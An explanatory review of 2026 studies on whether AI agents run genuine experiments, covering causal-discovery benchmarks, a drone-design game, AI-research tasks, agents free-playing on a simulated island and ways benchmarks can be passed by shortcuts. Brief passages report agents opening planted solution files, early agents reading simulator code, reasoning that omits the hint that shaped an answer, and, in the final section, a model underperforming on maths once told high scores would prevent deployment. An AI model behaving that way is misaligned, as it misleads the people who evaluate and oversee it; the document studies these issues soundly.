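A written five-step procedure also led three models that had run no controlled experiments to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per game. They found the exact causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran such experiments without being told to, found the exact causes in every game. But two other models that experimented on their own scored only 60% and 53%, lower than two of the three models that needed the procedure. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the ability is therefore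 too strong.

It is mainly the weaker models that run few controlled experiments. Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the errors that Liu and colleagues traced in linear games, while the three other models with at least 20 errors made 215 combined. In the nonlinear games, eight models typically ran 5 to 12 controlled experiments without special instructions. They included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 typically ran none, with or without extended reasoning, and Qwen3.7 Plus ran one.

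### Hidden causes and missing drones

Every variable in Causal Discovery Bench is measured, but *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on problems where some causes are hidden, measurements contain errors, or the agent sees a biased sample. The agent designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect seven parts, such as the engine and antenna. It has 200 drones to test in up to ten batches before it submits a final design, which the researchers test on 1,000 drones.

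In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones whose antennas break in a storm are more likely to return. The agent can inspect only the drones that return. It sees many broken antennas and may decide to strengthen the antennas, which means fewer drones return. It could avoid this mistake by sending out some drones with strong antennas and some with weak ones, then comparing how many survive.

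In another group, hidden electromagnetic interference destroys drones and is worst at low altitude, so altitude looks like the cause. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university that led the work, compares this to an error William Farr made in the 1850s. Farr found fewer cholera deaths on higher ground in London and concluded that altitude protected people, but contaminated water lower down was causing the deaths.

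Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 68.0% of drones surviving on average. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85% survival, and random designs 52%. Removing the bias from the sample raised average survival by 8.7 percentage points when agents ran their own tests. On the biased samples, agents that received all the data at once did slightly better than agents that chose tests (65.4% against 63.8%), but the two setups also differed in other ways.

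Scores vary widely between scenarios. On CausalGame's *Leaderboard*, which lists slightly different scores for 29 models, Opus 4.5 averages 80.7% on the antenna scenarios, 64.8% on the interference scenarios and 29.8% on one with noisy weather. DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 88.7% on the antenna scenarios, although the stated optimum there is about 82%. Some of these scores may predate the researchers' fix for a leak that let agents read a scenario's name. Even with the leak, no design should beat a true optimum by that much, so the stated figure cannot be the limit in every antenna scenario.

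The optimum is also a demanding standard, because it comes from the hidden rules and not from how well a perfect experimenter could do with 200 drones. If an agent divides the drones into ten equal batches, a good design can easily look worse than a mediocre one, because a design with a true survival rate of 75% will score below 65% or above 85% about one time in five.

Chance may explain some of the mistakes that Chen and colleagues found in the records. In 9.7% of 504 games with the antenna problem, the agent tried a weak antenna and then submitted a strong one. In one of these games, Opus 4.5 saw 70% survive with a weak antenna and still submitted a strong one. The researchers also count it as a failure when an agent tries no more than two settings for at least one part, which happened in 74.4% of games. But control of variables often produces this pattern, and an agent with ten batches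 and seven parts can hardly avoid it.

Each agent also wrote a report explaining its design, and only 5% to 7% of runs earned credit for explaining the causes. Three language models graded the reports and agreed only moderately on this part. An agent could also choose a test well and still write a poor report. Still, the grades for causal explanation seem useful. Among agents that had reached 75% to 85% survival while testing, those that fully explained the causes did 3 points better in the final test, on average, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

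### Experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested agents on eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The agent reads the task, describes an experiment, sees the results and decides what to try next. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so differences in programming skill should not matter much. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

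The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and had the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers compared models with the best attempt. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model would be twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to do one of the eight tasks, but the ratio for the other seven was almost the same (2.25). Its advantage in the quality of the final result was smaller, as it improved the score from a deliberately weak starting solution by 14% more than the best experts did. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

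The experts were still better at judging whether a result was due to chance. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, which was 1.72 times as efficient as the experts overall, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while experts usually made one change at a time. Grouping runs makes it harder to abandon a bad idea early, though it does not confound the evidence if each run changes only one thing.

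Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final solutions from models and found no truly new component in any of them. The better ones mostly combined published methods, as did 72% of the experts' solutions. The experts did not invent new components either, so the lack of them reflects a limit of what the tasks drew out rather than a difference between people and models.

### Why the results differ

| | Causal Discovery Bench | CausalGame | TasteVal |
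|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the newest models tested | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Subject | Variables with random names | Drones in an invented setting | AI research |
| Feedback | Noisy samples, all variables measured | Small batches, some causes hidden | A fast, fairly precise score |
| Success | Naming the exact direct causes | Drones surviving, with a separate grade for the explanation | A good score with little computing |

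The age of the models explains much of the difference. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.5, the best model in CausalGame, and found it only 0.12 times as efficient as the experts. GPT-5.5 scored 0.47 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.50, so the models in CausalGame also did worse than people in TasteVal. The newer Opus 5.5 was about 19 times as efficient as Opus 4.5. Causal Discovery Bench shows a similar pattern. On a harder set of problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash found the exact causes in 91% of cases, and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 36%. Chen and colleagues did not test GPT-6 or any Claude 5 model, so their results do not show how well newer agents handle hidden causes.

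Feedback matters too, because older models did well when it was exact. In Wu, Zhang and Zhang's BBQ-Bench, a model has to identify a hidden rule for numbers or strings of letters by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the problems, more than a group of 12 first-year MIT students did. It identified the rule 3a − 10b + 5c in three queries, the fewest that can determine three unknown numbers. Some models took hints from the test questions, so the scores may overstate how much they learned from their own queries.

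A model can reach the wrong answer even when feedback is exact. In one of these problems, GPT-4.1 kept trying strings whose letters were in alphabetical order. It inferred that the rule depended on a letter's position, when it depended on the letter's alphabetical rank. Its tests could not distinguish the two rules, much like those of Wason's student in the 2-4-6 task. When it finally tried an unsorted string, the result contradicted its rule, but it failed to detect this.

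TasteVal's clear score may have helped its agents in the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four tasks and told agents only that the final result would be measured somehow. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the score. But if the drops are real, the agents' success depends partly on having a reliable measure of progress, which researchers often have to build themselves.

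The effect of familiarity is less clear. AI research is well documented, and the agents in TasteVal could search the web, so they could start from methods that already worked. The random names in Causal Discovery Bench remove that advantage. Prior knowledge can also mislead agents, as it might if one assumes a drone needs a working antenna. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this by withdrawing or reversing the evidence in scientific problems. Claude agents answered 95% of the original problems correctly, but only 41% of their answers were both correct and grounded in the evidence. When the researchers hid gene names, agents were more likely to change their answers after the evidence was reversed.

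The benchmarks also reward different things. An agent in TasteVal can find a better way to train a model without knowing why it works, just as many children opened all five boxes in the Box Task without learning the rule. In Causal Discovery Bench, an agent fails if it includes a single indirect cause in its answer, even if changing that cause would reliably improve the outcome. Opus 5.5's result shows that it can choose productive experiments and use what it learns to choose the next ones. To find out whether it also understands the causes, researchers would have to ask it to predict what happens when conditions change.

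## Do agents experiment when nobody asks them to?

Nobody gave the preschoolers in Schulz and Bonawitz's lever study a task, but most of the agents described so far were told to find a rule or a cause. Their good tests may only show that these agents follow instructions well. In ordinary work, an agent that gets an odd result while fixing a program has to decide for itself whether to look into it.

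Two studies from 2026 examine what agents do when nobody asks them to experiment. In one, agents with no task ran their own experiments. In the other, agents working on a task often ignored a file that contained the answer.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an agent on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each. The agent was Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. It received the position and shape of every object as text, and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The researchers also built in a hidden rule that new cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough.

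Each session began with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the island returned to its starting state and the agent lost its conversation history, but it kept a folder of notes, with one file for events and another for knowledge and techniques. The agents could not see the simulator's code. In early trials that did not block access to the code, some agents read it.

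The agents climbed, stacked cubes into towers, laid out pictures on the ground and bowled with the rock. They started from identical conditions but soon behaved differently. Agent 12 drew a new figure in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, while eight others found a way up the Spire.

Cloos and colleagues argue that much of this behaviour resembles play. They call an episode an experiment if the agent states a hypothesis, tests it systematically and records a discovery. Their definition omits the requirement that the test distinguish between rival explanations, although their most detailed example meets it.

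### A block thrown in mid-air

In its fourth hour, agent 1 threw a block straight up while standing and measured a peak height of 19.55 units. Two hours later it jumped, waited 0.20 seconds and threw a block upward at the same speed. It expected a peak of about 26, roughly the height of the standing throw plus the height of a jump, but the block reached 32.24. The agent wrote, "There's a 6m discrepancy I don't fully understand."

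The agent first checked its figures by jumping with the block in its hands and measuring how high both went. This corrected a height it had misremembered but did not explain the extra six units. It then proposed that a thrown block inherits some of the thrower's upward motion.

The agent chose to make its next mid-air throw while falling. Another throw on the way up would have been a poor test, because a high release point also helps the block go higher. If only the release height mattered, the block should still beat the standing throw, since the agent would be above the ground. If the block inherits the body's motion, the fall should weaken the throw. The agent predicted a lower peak in writing before it acted. It waited 0.35 seconds after jumping, threw, and measured a peak of 16.27, which is below the standing throw.

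This was a single throw, and throws with the same delay could differ by about two units. But in the next hour the agent varied the delay and found that peaks fell steadily, from 43.95 with a delay of 0.10 seconds to 24.39 with a delay of 0.25. Agent 9 independently ran the same kind of test at a much lower throwing speed and measured 25.62 when rising, 8.77 when standing and 8.07 when falling.

The simulator's code confirms the explanation. It sets the velocity of a thrown object to

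v(object) = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v(body)

where s is the throwing speed (at most 10), d is the chosen direction, u points straight up and v(body) is the thrower's velocity. The researchers had not asked for the last term and did not know it was there. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, had added it while writing the code. Objects inherit a thrower's motion in the real world too, so the agent could have recalled the idea from its training, but it could not have known that this simulator included it.

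The agent got the direction of the effect right but never measured the 0.35. When it later threw from a raised platform, it predicted a peak of about 54, but the actual peak was 62.03. It also called 0.10 seconds the optimal delay, although that was the shortest one it had tried.

Cloos and colleagues chose this episode because it was a good one. They then searched the other runs for the same discovery, counting only agents that had both stated the explanation and run a test to rule out release height. Six of the thirteen Opus agents qualified. None of the thirteen Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents or thirteen Haiku 4.5 agents made the discovery, but they had only ten hours. Only three Opus agents had made it by then, and a difference of three to zero could easily be due to chance.

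### What the agents learned

The researchers next gave the thirteen experienced agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen new agents whose notes contained only instructions for note-taking.

| Task | After thirty hours | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
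| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, all above 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers, so an agent that built more had to know how to make cubes with the rock. An agent did not need thirty hours to learn this. One new agent built two towers, said this was the maximum, and then noticed an extra cube near the rock. It threw the rock hard to see whether more would appear, then built five towers.

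The experienced and new agents ran the same model and differed only in their notes. Cloos and colleagues could therefore test how much a piece of knowledge helped an agent by deleting it and changing nothing else. They picked three agents, erased every mention of one belief from each agent's notes, and ran the edited and original versions five times on every task.

Without its notes on making cubes, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other three tasks did not clearly change. When agent 1 lost its notes on throwing in mid-jump, its time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it put more objects on the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable. So deleting notes sometimes affected more than the skill they described.

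The deletions show that the agents used what they had written, but not how they learned it, since deleting a technique copied from a manual would have had the same effect. Similarly, the comparison with new agents shows that thirty hours of experience helped, but not that the agents benefited from choosing their own activities. To show that, the researchers would need a yoked control, such as an agent that reads the record of another agent's thirty hours and writes its own notes. A group that spent the thirty hours on assigned exercises would also be useful.

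### Wrong notes

Some experienced agents did worse than beginners, and their notes help explain why. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. When the researchers erased this false belief, the agent built taller towers.

Agent 12 recorded that a jump lifted it by about 0.02 units and marked this "verified", but Agent 1 measured about 6.5 units in the same simulator. Agent 12 concluded that climbing was "a dead end" and advised its future self not to waste time on it. It never stood on a raised platform in its thirty hours or in the later tasks.

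In another error, an agent working in a simulator without air concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The agent's evidence was confounded because the throws it compared differed in more than the object thrown, and it relied instead on an explanation that would have been reasonable in the real world.

Agent 10 caught its own mistake. It believed it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles, recorded this and built a monument to it. It then tried for fifty cycles, and its program reported that all fifty had succeeded in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so the agent realised that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It corrected its notes, added a pause between catches and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

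Agent 10 could discover its error by juggling again, because a longer attempt gave an impossible result. Agent 12's belief discouraged it from making the attempts that would have refuted the belief. An agent whose task required climbing might have found the mistake, but agent 12 had no such task and could keep drawing pictures instead.

### Had the researchers already asked for curiosity?

The agents had no assigned goal, but a file in each agent's folder told it that it was "naturally curious", got bored easily and loved exploring and learning new things. An agent that follows instructions well would explore after reading this, so the main result could be another example of agents following instructions.

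Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with most of the other instructions removed. They found no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description of a curious character evidently did not cause Opus 4.7 to build, climb and draw.

These five runs do not settle whether agents experiment without being asked. The agents still had the original template for their notes, with instructions to mark unverified ideas as hypotheses and write down what would confirm or refute each one. That is close to asking for the kind of test agent 1 ran. The agents also kept receiving automatic messages with instructions not to stop. A stricter setup would give the agent a blank notes file and let it do nothing.

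The curious character was not enough to produce the behaviour either. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the same file but took up a much narrower range of activities. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, so the difference could come from the model or the software around it.

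*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), an earlier study of agents without tasks, has the same problem. Its prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore.

The setting also matters. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), ten models had access to records in public-service scenarios but no definite task. They read the records in 96.9% of runs, but produced a document or took up a task of their own in only 18.7%. In about a third of runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in a sandbox without the public-service context. Waiting is sensible when an agent is among public records, but there is little reason for it on a toy island. When the researchers assigned a task, the agents produced a document in 86.0% of runs, but read the records first in only half.

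### How far to trust the labels

Cloos and colleagues had 390 hours of activity from the main runs alone, so they used a language model, Opus 4.7, to sort it. The same model ran the agents, and it might rely too heavily on their accounts, which were not always accurate. Agent 10's notes, for instance, described ten cycles of juggling that had mostly not happened.

The definition of an experiment on the activity timelines is also too broad. It includes jumping to reach a higher platform, even if the agent has done it many times and is only trying to get up there. The labels can miss real experiments too, because the model had to merge any activity shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring one. A test that takes two throws could be labelled as part of an hour of building. The timelines are a reasonable guide to how varied the agents' days were, but a poor measure of how much they experimented.

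The best evidence is independent of these labels: the simulator's record of where the blocks went, the simulator code that shows which explanation was right, and the numerical scores on the later tasks. This evidence clearly shows that some agents ran informative tests nobody had specified and later used what they found, but it is much less clear how often they did so.

Unlike the bead study by Cook and colleagues, the island study has no comparison group with less to learn. Researchers could create one by giving some agents a note that explains mid-air throws, and then check whether those agents test such throws less often.

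### Answers left in the workspace

Agent 1 began its experiment when it noticed an unexpected result. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents follow up on something unexpected during a task. The researchers put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, then recorded whether the agent saw the solution and whether it opened or ran it.

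The researchers used three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of varied jobs on a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix. For both, the agent's working folder contained the solution in a file called "solution.sh". AppWorld consists of everyday digital tasks, such as managing messages and calendars. For this benchmark, they added a command described as returning the complete solution. AppWorld's instructions told agents to read the list of commands first, so nearly all the agents saw the added command.

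In the table, the first figure is the share of runs in which the agent saw the solution, and the second is the share in which the agent opened or used it.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

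Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they find. This is true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning opened the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they saw it.

**Tools.** Agents opened the solution less often when they had a file-editing tool in addition to the command line. With gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench, the rate fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor start editing before they have looked around. But these agents also fixed more bugs, including on the original benchmark, where there was no solution to find.

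With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution more often on two benchmarks. The rate rose from 11% of runs with low reasoning effort to 37% with high effort on Terminal-Bench, and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-Bench. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero.

The researchers also trained versions of Command A Reasoning on different kinds of task. The version trained on AppWorld tasks solved more of them on the first attempt than the version trained on varied terminal tasks (44% against 35%), but used the solution command less often (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten attempts at each task, the more broadly trained version solved slightly more, which suggests it tried a wider range of approaches. On SWE-Bench, however, the version trained narrowly on fixing bugs opened the solution more often than the one trained on terminal tasks. All three attempts to train agents to follow up unexpected findings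 failed.

### Ignoring the answer or declining to use it

An agent that leaves an answer file alone may be behaving well, just as a student who finds the answer key during an exam should not read it. The prompts told the agents to complete the task "all by yourself". In context, this meant not asking the user for help, but an agent could take it more broadly. A low curiosity score may therefore partly reflect honesty.

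To look for signs of this in the agents' written reasoning, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the runs in which an agent saw the solution and did not use it. The agent never mentioned the solution in 50% to 99.6% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It stated a preference for solving the task itself in at most 4.9%, and never called the solution a possible trap. The researchers checked 50 of these classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct. However, the missing mentions do not prove that the agents failed to notice the solution, because an agent trained to stick to its assigned work might pass over it without writing down why.

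The file names provide better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers also put the solution in a file called "README.md", the usual name for a project's introductory notes. An agent cannot know that such a file contains an answer until it opens it, so honesty is no reason to leave it closed. Yet gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as it opened "solution.sh". The main Terminal-Bench prompt also told the agent to investigate, before starting work, every file it discovered, so leaving the file closed disobeyed an instruction and is hard to explain as conscientiousness.

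Honesty is a more plausible explanation on AppWorld, where the command's description made its purpose obvious and agents were not told to try every command. Agents also used the solution least often there.

Another experiment prompted gpt-oss-120b, when it first saw the file on Terminal-Bench, to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The share of runs in which it used the solution rose from 37% to 53%. When the task instructions told it to find and run the file, the share was 95%. The model could therefore use the solution, but the instruction both drew its attention to the file and gave it permission to use it. A fairer test of curiosity would leave something useful that nobody could object to the agent using, such as a note that a program it needs has moved to another folder.

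The comparison with the island is limited because it involves different models. Engländer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning, all open-weight models from 2025, which anyone can download. They did not test Opus 4.7. The agents that investigated a surprising throw and the agents that passed over an answer file therefore differed in both their model and whether they had a task, and either difference could explain the contrast.

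## Which shortcuts can pass these tests, and what rules them out?

A shortcut is a way to score well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. A good score on a blicket game is evidence of experimenting only if no shortcut would have earned the same score.

Research on apes shows how easily scientists can overlook this. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes human language, and by 1978 many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares that work with recent claims that AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Admirers took this as a new phrase for the swan, but she might have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both.

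The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs but only repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you". An animal could produce the same sequence by signing almost at random until it got the orange.

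Summerfield and colleagues blame the mistake on anecdotes, generous interpretation and a lack of control conditions. The researchers who made it also had no null hypothesis, meaning a more ordinary explanation that the evidence has to rule out. When an agent appears to experiment, each shortcut it might have used is a null hypothesis.

### Remembering the published task

Psychologists have published papers on blicket detectors since 2000, so language models have very probably learned about them in training. GX-Chen and colleagues kept the word "blicket" in all three versions of their instructions. They chose the blickets at random for each game, so a model could not recall which objects were blickets, but it could still recall how the task usually works.

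With eight objects, the ideal tester starts with 512 possible explanations, or 9 bits of uncertainty. A model that has memorized the usual setup, two blickets and an OR or AND rule, starts with only 56 (28 pairs times two rules), or 5.8 bits. Memorization therefore removes about a third of the uncertainty before the first test.

Two of the three versions also mentioned "blicketness" inside the blickets, which hints at the AND rule. Lucas and colleagues had used the same hint. Since the main comparison uses each model's best version, the hint may have raised some of the scores on AND machines.

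The simplest control is a new name, such as "nexioms", which Samiei and colleagues used. They also excluded four people with prior experience of the task. But researchers can't exclude a model for having read the literature, and a machine that responds to certain objects is easy to recognise under any name. Liu and colleagues go further by using random strings as names and giving each problem a different causal structure.

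Another option is to change the answer. A model that recognises Wason's 2-4-6 task can reply "increasing numbers". Jhaveri and colleagues start games from numbers such as −9, 55, −71 and use rules such as "the middle number is the largest", so the famous answer doesn't help.

### Trying every combination

An agent with enough moves can try every combination of objects and read the answer from the results. With N objects there are 2ᴺ combinations, counting the empty machine. An agent that moves one object at a time can see them all in 2ᴺ − 1 moves, because it sees the starting combination before its first move.

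"Moving" an object means putting it on the machine if it is off and taking it off if it is on. With four objects, A to D, the agent moves A, B, A, C, A, B, A, then D, and then repeats the first seven moves. Whatever the starting arrangement, it and the 15 that follow cover all 16 combinations without repeating any.

| Game | Objects | Combinations | Needed to see them all | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
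| GX-Chen and colleagues | 4 | 16 | 15 moves | 32 moves |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | 8 | 256 | 255 moves | 32 moves |
| Alderete and colleagues | 5 | 32 | 31 moves | 75 moves |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | 4 | 16 | 15 tests | 45 tests |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | 8 | 256 | 255 tests | 45 tests |

In the four-object game of GX-Chen and colleagues, an agent could try every combination and still have 17 of its 32 moves left. With eight objects, it can reach at most 33 combinations in 32 moves, or 13% of the total, so success is much better evidence of a good strategy.

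An agent can also try every answer. Jhaveri and colleagues count a blicket game as solved if any of the model's guesses is right, and the model guesses in every round. With four objects, two or three blickets and three possible rules, there are only 30 possible answers. A player who knew these answers and named a different one each round would solve every four-object game within the 45 rounds, without looking at any results. Accepting only one final answer would prevent this.

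Penalizing each test or tightly limiting the number of tests discourages exhaustive search. Researchers also need to know how well a player with no strategy would do. In the eight-object game, random moves ruled out about nine tenths of the explanations, so a model that does the same has not shown that it has a strategy.

### Following a fixed routine

A limit of 32 moves prevents exhaustive search with eight objects, but a player can still find the blickets with a fixed routine. A player who knows that there are two blickets and that the rule is OR or AND can clear the machine, put on objects 0 to 7 in order, and then take them off in the same order. The blickets are the object that turns the light on when it is added and the object that turns the light off when it is removed.

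If the blickets are objects 2 and 5, an OR machine lights when object 2 is added and goes dark when object 5 is removed. An AND machine lights when object 5 is added and goes dark when object 2 is removed, so the order of the two objects also reveals the rule. The routine takes 16 moves, plus at most eight to clear the machine, which fits within the limit.

If the player starts with an empty machine and stops when the light goes out, the routine takes 14 moves on average under the OR rule and 11 under the AND rule. The ideal tester needed 14.6 and 12.7 moves, although it had more explanations to rule out because it didn't know the number of blickets. A player can therefore get a perfect score and an excellent move count without deciding what to test next.

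In the four-object game of Samiei and colleagues, where a player can test any combination directly, the same routine needs only six tests. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful games on AND machines and fewer on OR machines. A player who ran the same full list every time would use the same number on both, so the difference suggests that the results at least affected when GPT-5 stopped.

Varying the number of blickets makes the routine less effective, because when there are three, the routine cannot identify the middle one. Altering the feedback is a more direct control. A player following a routine will choose the same next test whether the last result was on or off, but an experimenter's choice should often depend on that result. Samiei and colleagues altered the feedback for one group of people, the passive proposers, but not for any model.

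### Guessing the usual rule

A player who always answers "disjunctive" when Samiei and colleagues ask about the rule scores 50%, because half the machines follow the OR rule. If the player also picks two of the four objects at random, it gets both the rule and the objects right on one in six OR machines, which is about 8% of all machines.

A player who never considers the AND rule but tests sensibly does much better. This player tests each object alone, identifies both the blickets and the rule on every OR machine, and fails on every AND machine, for a full score of 50%. OpenAI's o4-mini also scored 50% overall, but it solved 18 of 24 OR machines and 6 of 24 AND machines. Researchers should report the score for each rule separately, because the combined score does not distinguish a model that sometimes solves AND machines from a player who never could.

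Balancing the rules limits how often a guess can be right. In their number game, Jhaveri and colleagues use each set of starting numbers four times, each time with a different one of the four matching rules as the answer. A player who always gives the most natural rule for those numbers is right at most one time in four.

In the easier version of Alderete and colleagues' changing machine, only object C lights the machine after the change. With one blicket, "all the blickets" and "any blicket" mean the same thing, so AND and OR machines behave identically and no test can tell them apart. The researchers still classified the new rule as disjunctive and marked an answer correct only if it gave that rule type. Agents usually gave the expected label, probably because it more naturally describes an object that works alone.

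### Using the rules in the instructions

Instructions that name the possible rules can give a player more information than the tests do. A machine with four objects has 16 combinations, each of which could turn it on or leave it off, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If all are equally likely, the player starts with 16 bits of uncertainty. Once the player knows that the rule is OR or AND, 32 explanations remain, so the instructions have supplied 11 bits and left 5 for the tests.

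The comparison is exaggerated, since no sensible learner would consider every strange rule as likely as a simple one. But it shows that trying every combination isn't always lazy, because a learner who assumes nothing about the rule can't be certain of it any other way.

Alderete and colleagues named both rules at the start, while Samiei and colleagues told people about them only after the testing.

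Researchers can avoid the problem by asking for the rule in the player's own words, as Jhaveri and colleagues did. A second language model marked the answers, and one of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions from the blicket game and agreed with 199. It also helps to use rules outside the familiar pair, such as Jhaveri and colleagues' "exactly one" rule or Alderete and colleagues' changing rule.

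### Succeeding without learning the rule

In the Box Task, most children who opened every box did not show that they had learned what the numbers on the keys meant. Agents can also succeed without the evidence to justify their answers. When Liu and colleagues compared six models on the same 15 problems, the two weakest gathered enough evidence to settle only 2% and 5% of the questions about which variables were causes, but they still named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of the problems. These models may have guessed from correlations in the observations, which the study's main measure did not count as evidence.

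Asking for predictions is one way to tell whether a player has learned a machine's rule or only a way to turn it on. Suppose the machine needs objects A and B to light, and a player has found only that it lights with all four objects on it. That player can turn it on every time but cannot say whether A, B and C would light it. A player who has learned the rule can predict the results of combinations that nobody has tried.

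Another check is to change the objects and keep the rule. Someone who has learned that a machine needs two objects together should solve it faster with new objects. GX-Chen and colleagues used new objects in their text version of Lucas and colleagues' study, but the models only read the evidence and did not choose any tests.

Researchers can check whether an answer depends on the evidence by replacing the record of one game with a record from another machine. If it does, the answer should change to match the new record. GX-Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did something close to this when they gave models ready-made evidence of different quality.

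### Telling a story afterwards

Language models describe their work fluently, so it is easy to give them too much credit. A model can call a lucky move a test, or give a reason that played no part in its choice. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint often changed the model's answer, but the model mentioned it in its written reasoning in only 20% to 30% of cases.

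More writing isn't a sign of better reasoning either. In the eight-object game of GX-Chen and colleagues, models that wrote more while answering the questions tended to be right less often (a rank correlation of −0.30). Harder games may have caused both the longer answers and the mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that writing more causes mistakes.

To check whether a model's stated guess was stable, Jhaveri and colleagues took 100 guesses from Qwen3-8B and had the model answer again ten times from the same point in each game. On average, 82% of the new answers agreed with the original. The stated guess was therefore usually the model's most likely answer, but this doesn't show that the model used it to choose the next test.

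Cloos and colleagues have the best control for this problem, because they edited the agents' notes. The agent that lost its notes on making cubes built fewer towers, so those notes affected what it did and weren't just a record of its past. But deleting notes can't show whether the agent gained that knowledge through a good experiment.

That requires a record of the agent's actions. In one episode, an agent reached a ledge that had seemed too high. It removed one supporting block, tried the same climb again, and used the difference to estimate how high it could climb. This was a controlled comparison, and the simulator's record can confirm what the agent did. But the researchers picked the episode from hundreds of hours of activity, so, like the "water bird" example, it can't show how typical the behaviour was.

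Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what counts as an experiment and then counting every case, including failures. They should also choose their main measure before they see the results. Alderete and colleagues discovered partway through their runs that some agents stopped just as the rule changed, and only then adopted a measure that left those games out. The measure is reasonable and they applied it to every run, but a new study would give stronger evidence if it chose the measure at the start.

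### Behaving differently in a test

A blicket game looks like a puzzle, and a model that recognises one may be more careful than usual, trying combinations because it expects a trick. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Careful performance in an obvious test can demonstrate capability but is weak evidence of what the model does in ordinary work.

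Suspicion of being tested can also lower a model's score. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model did worse at mathematics after learning that its developers would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right.

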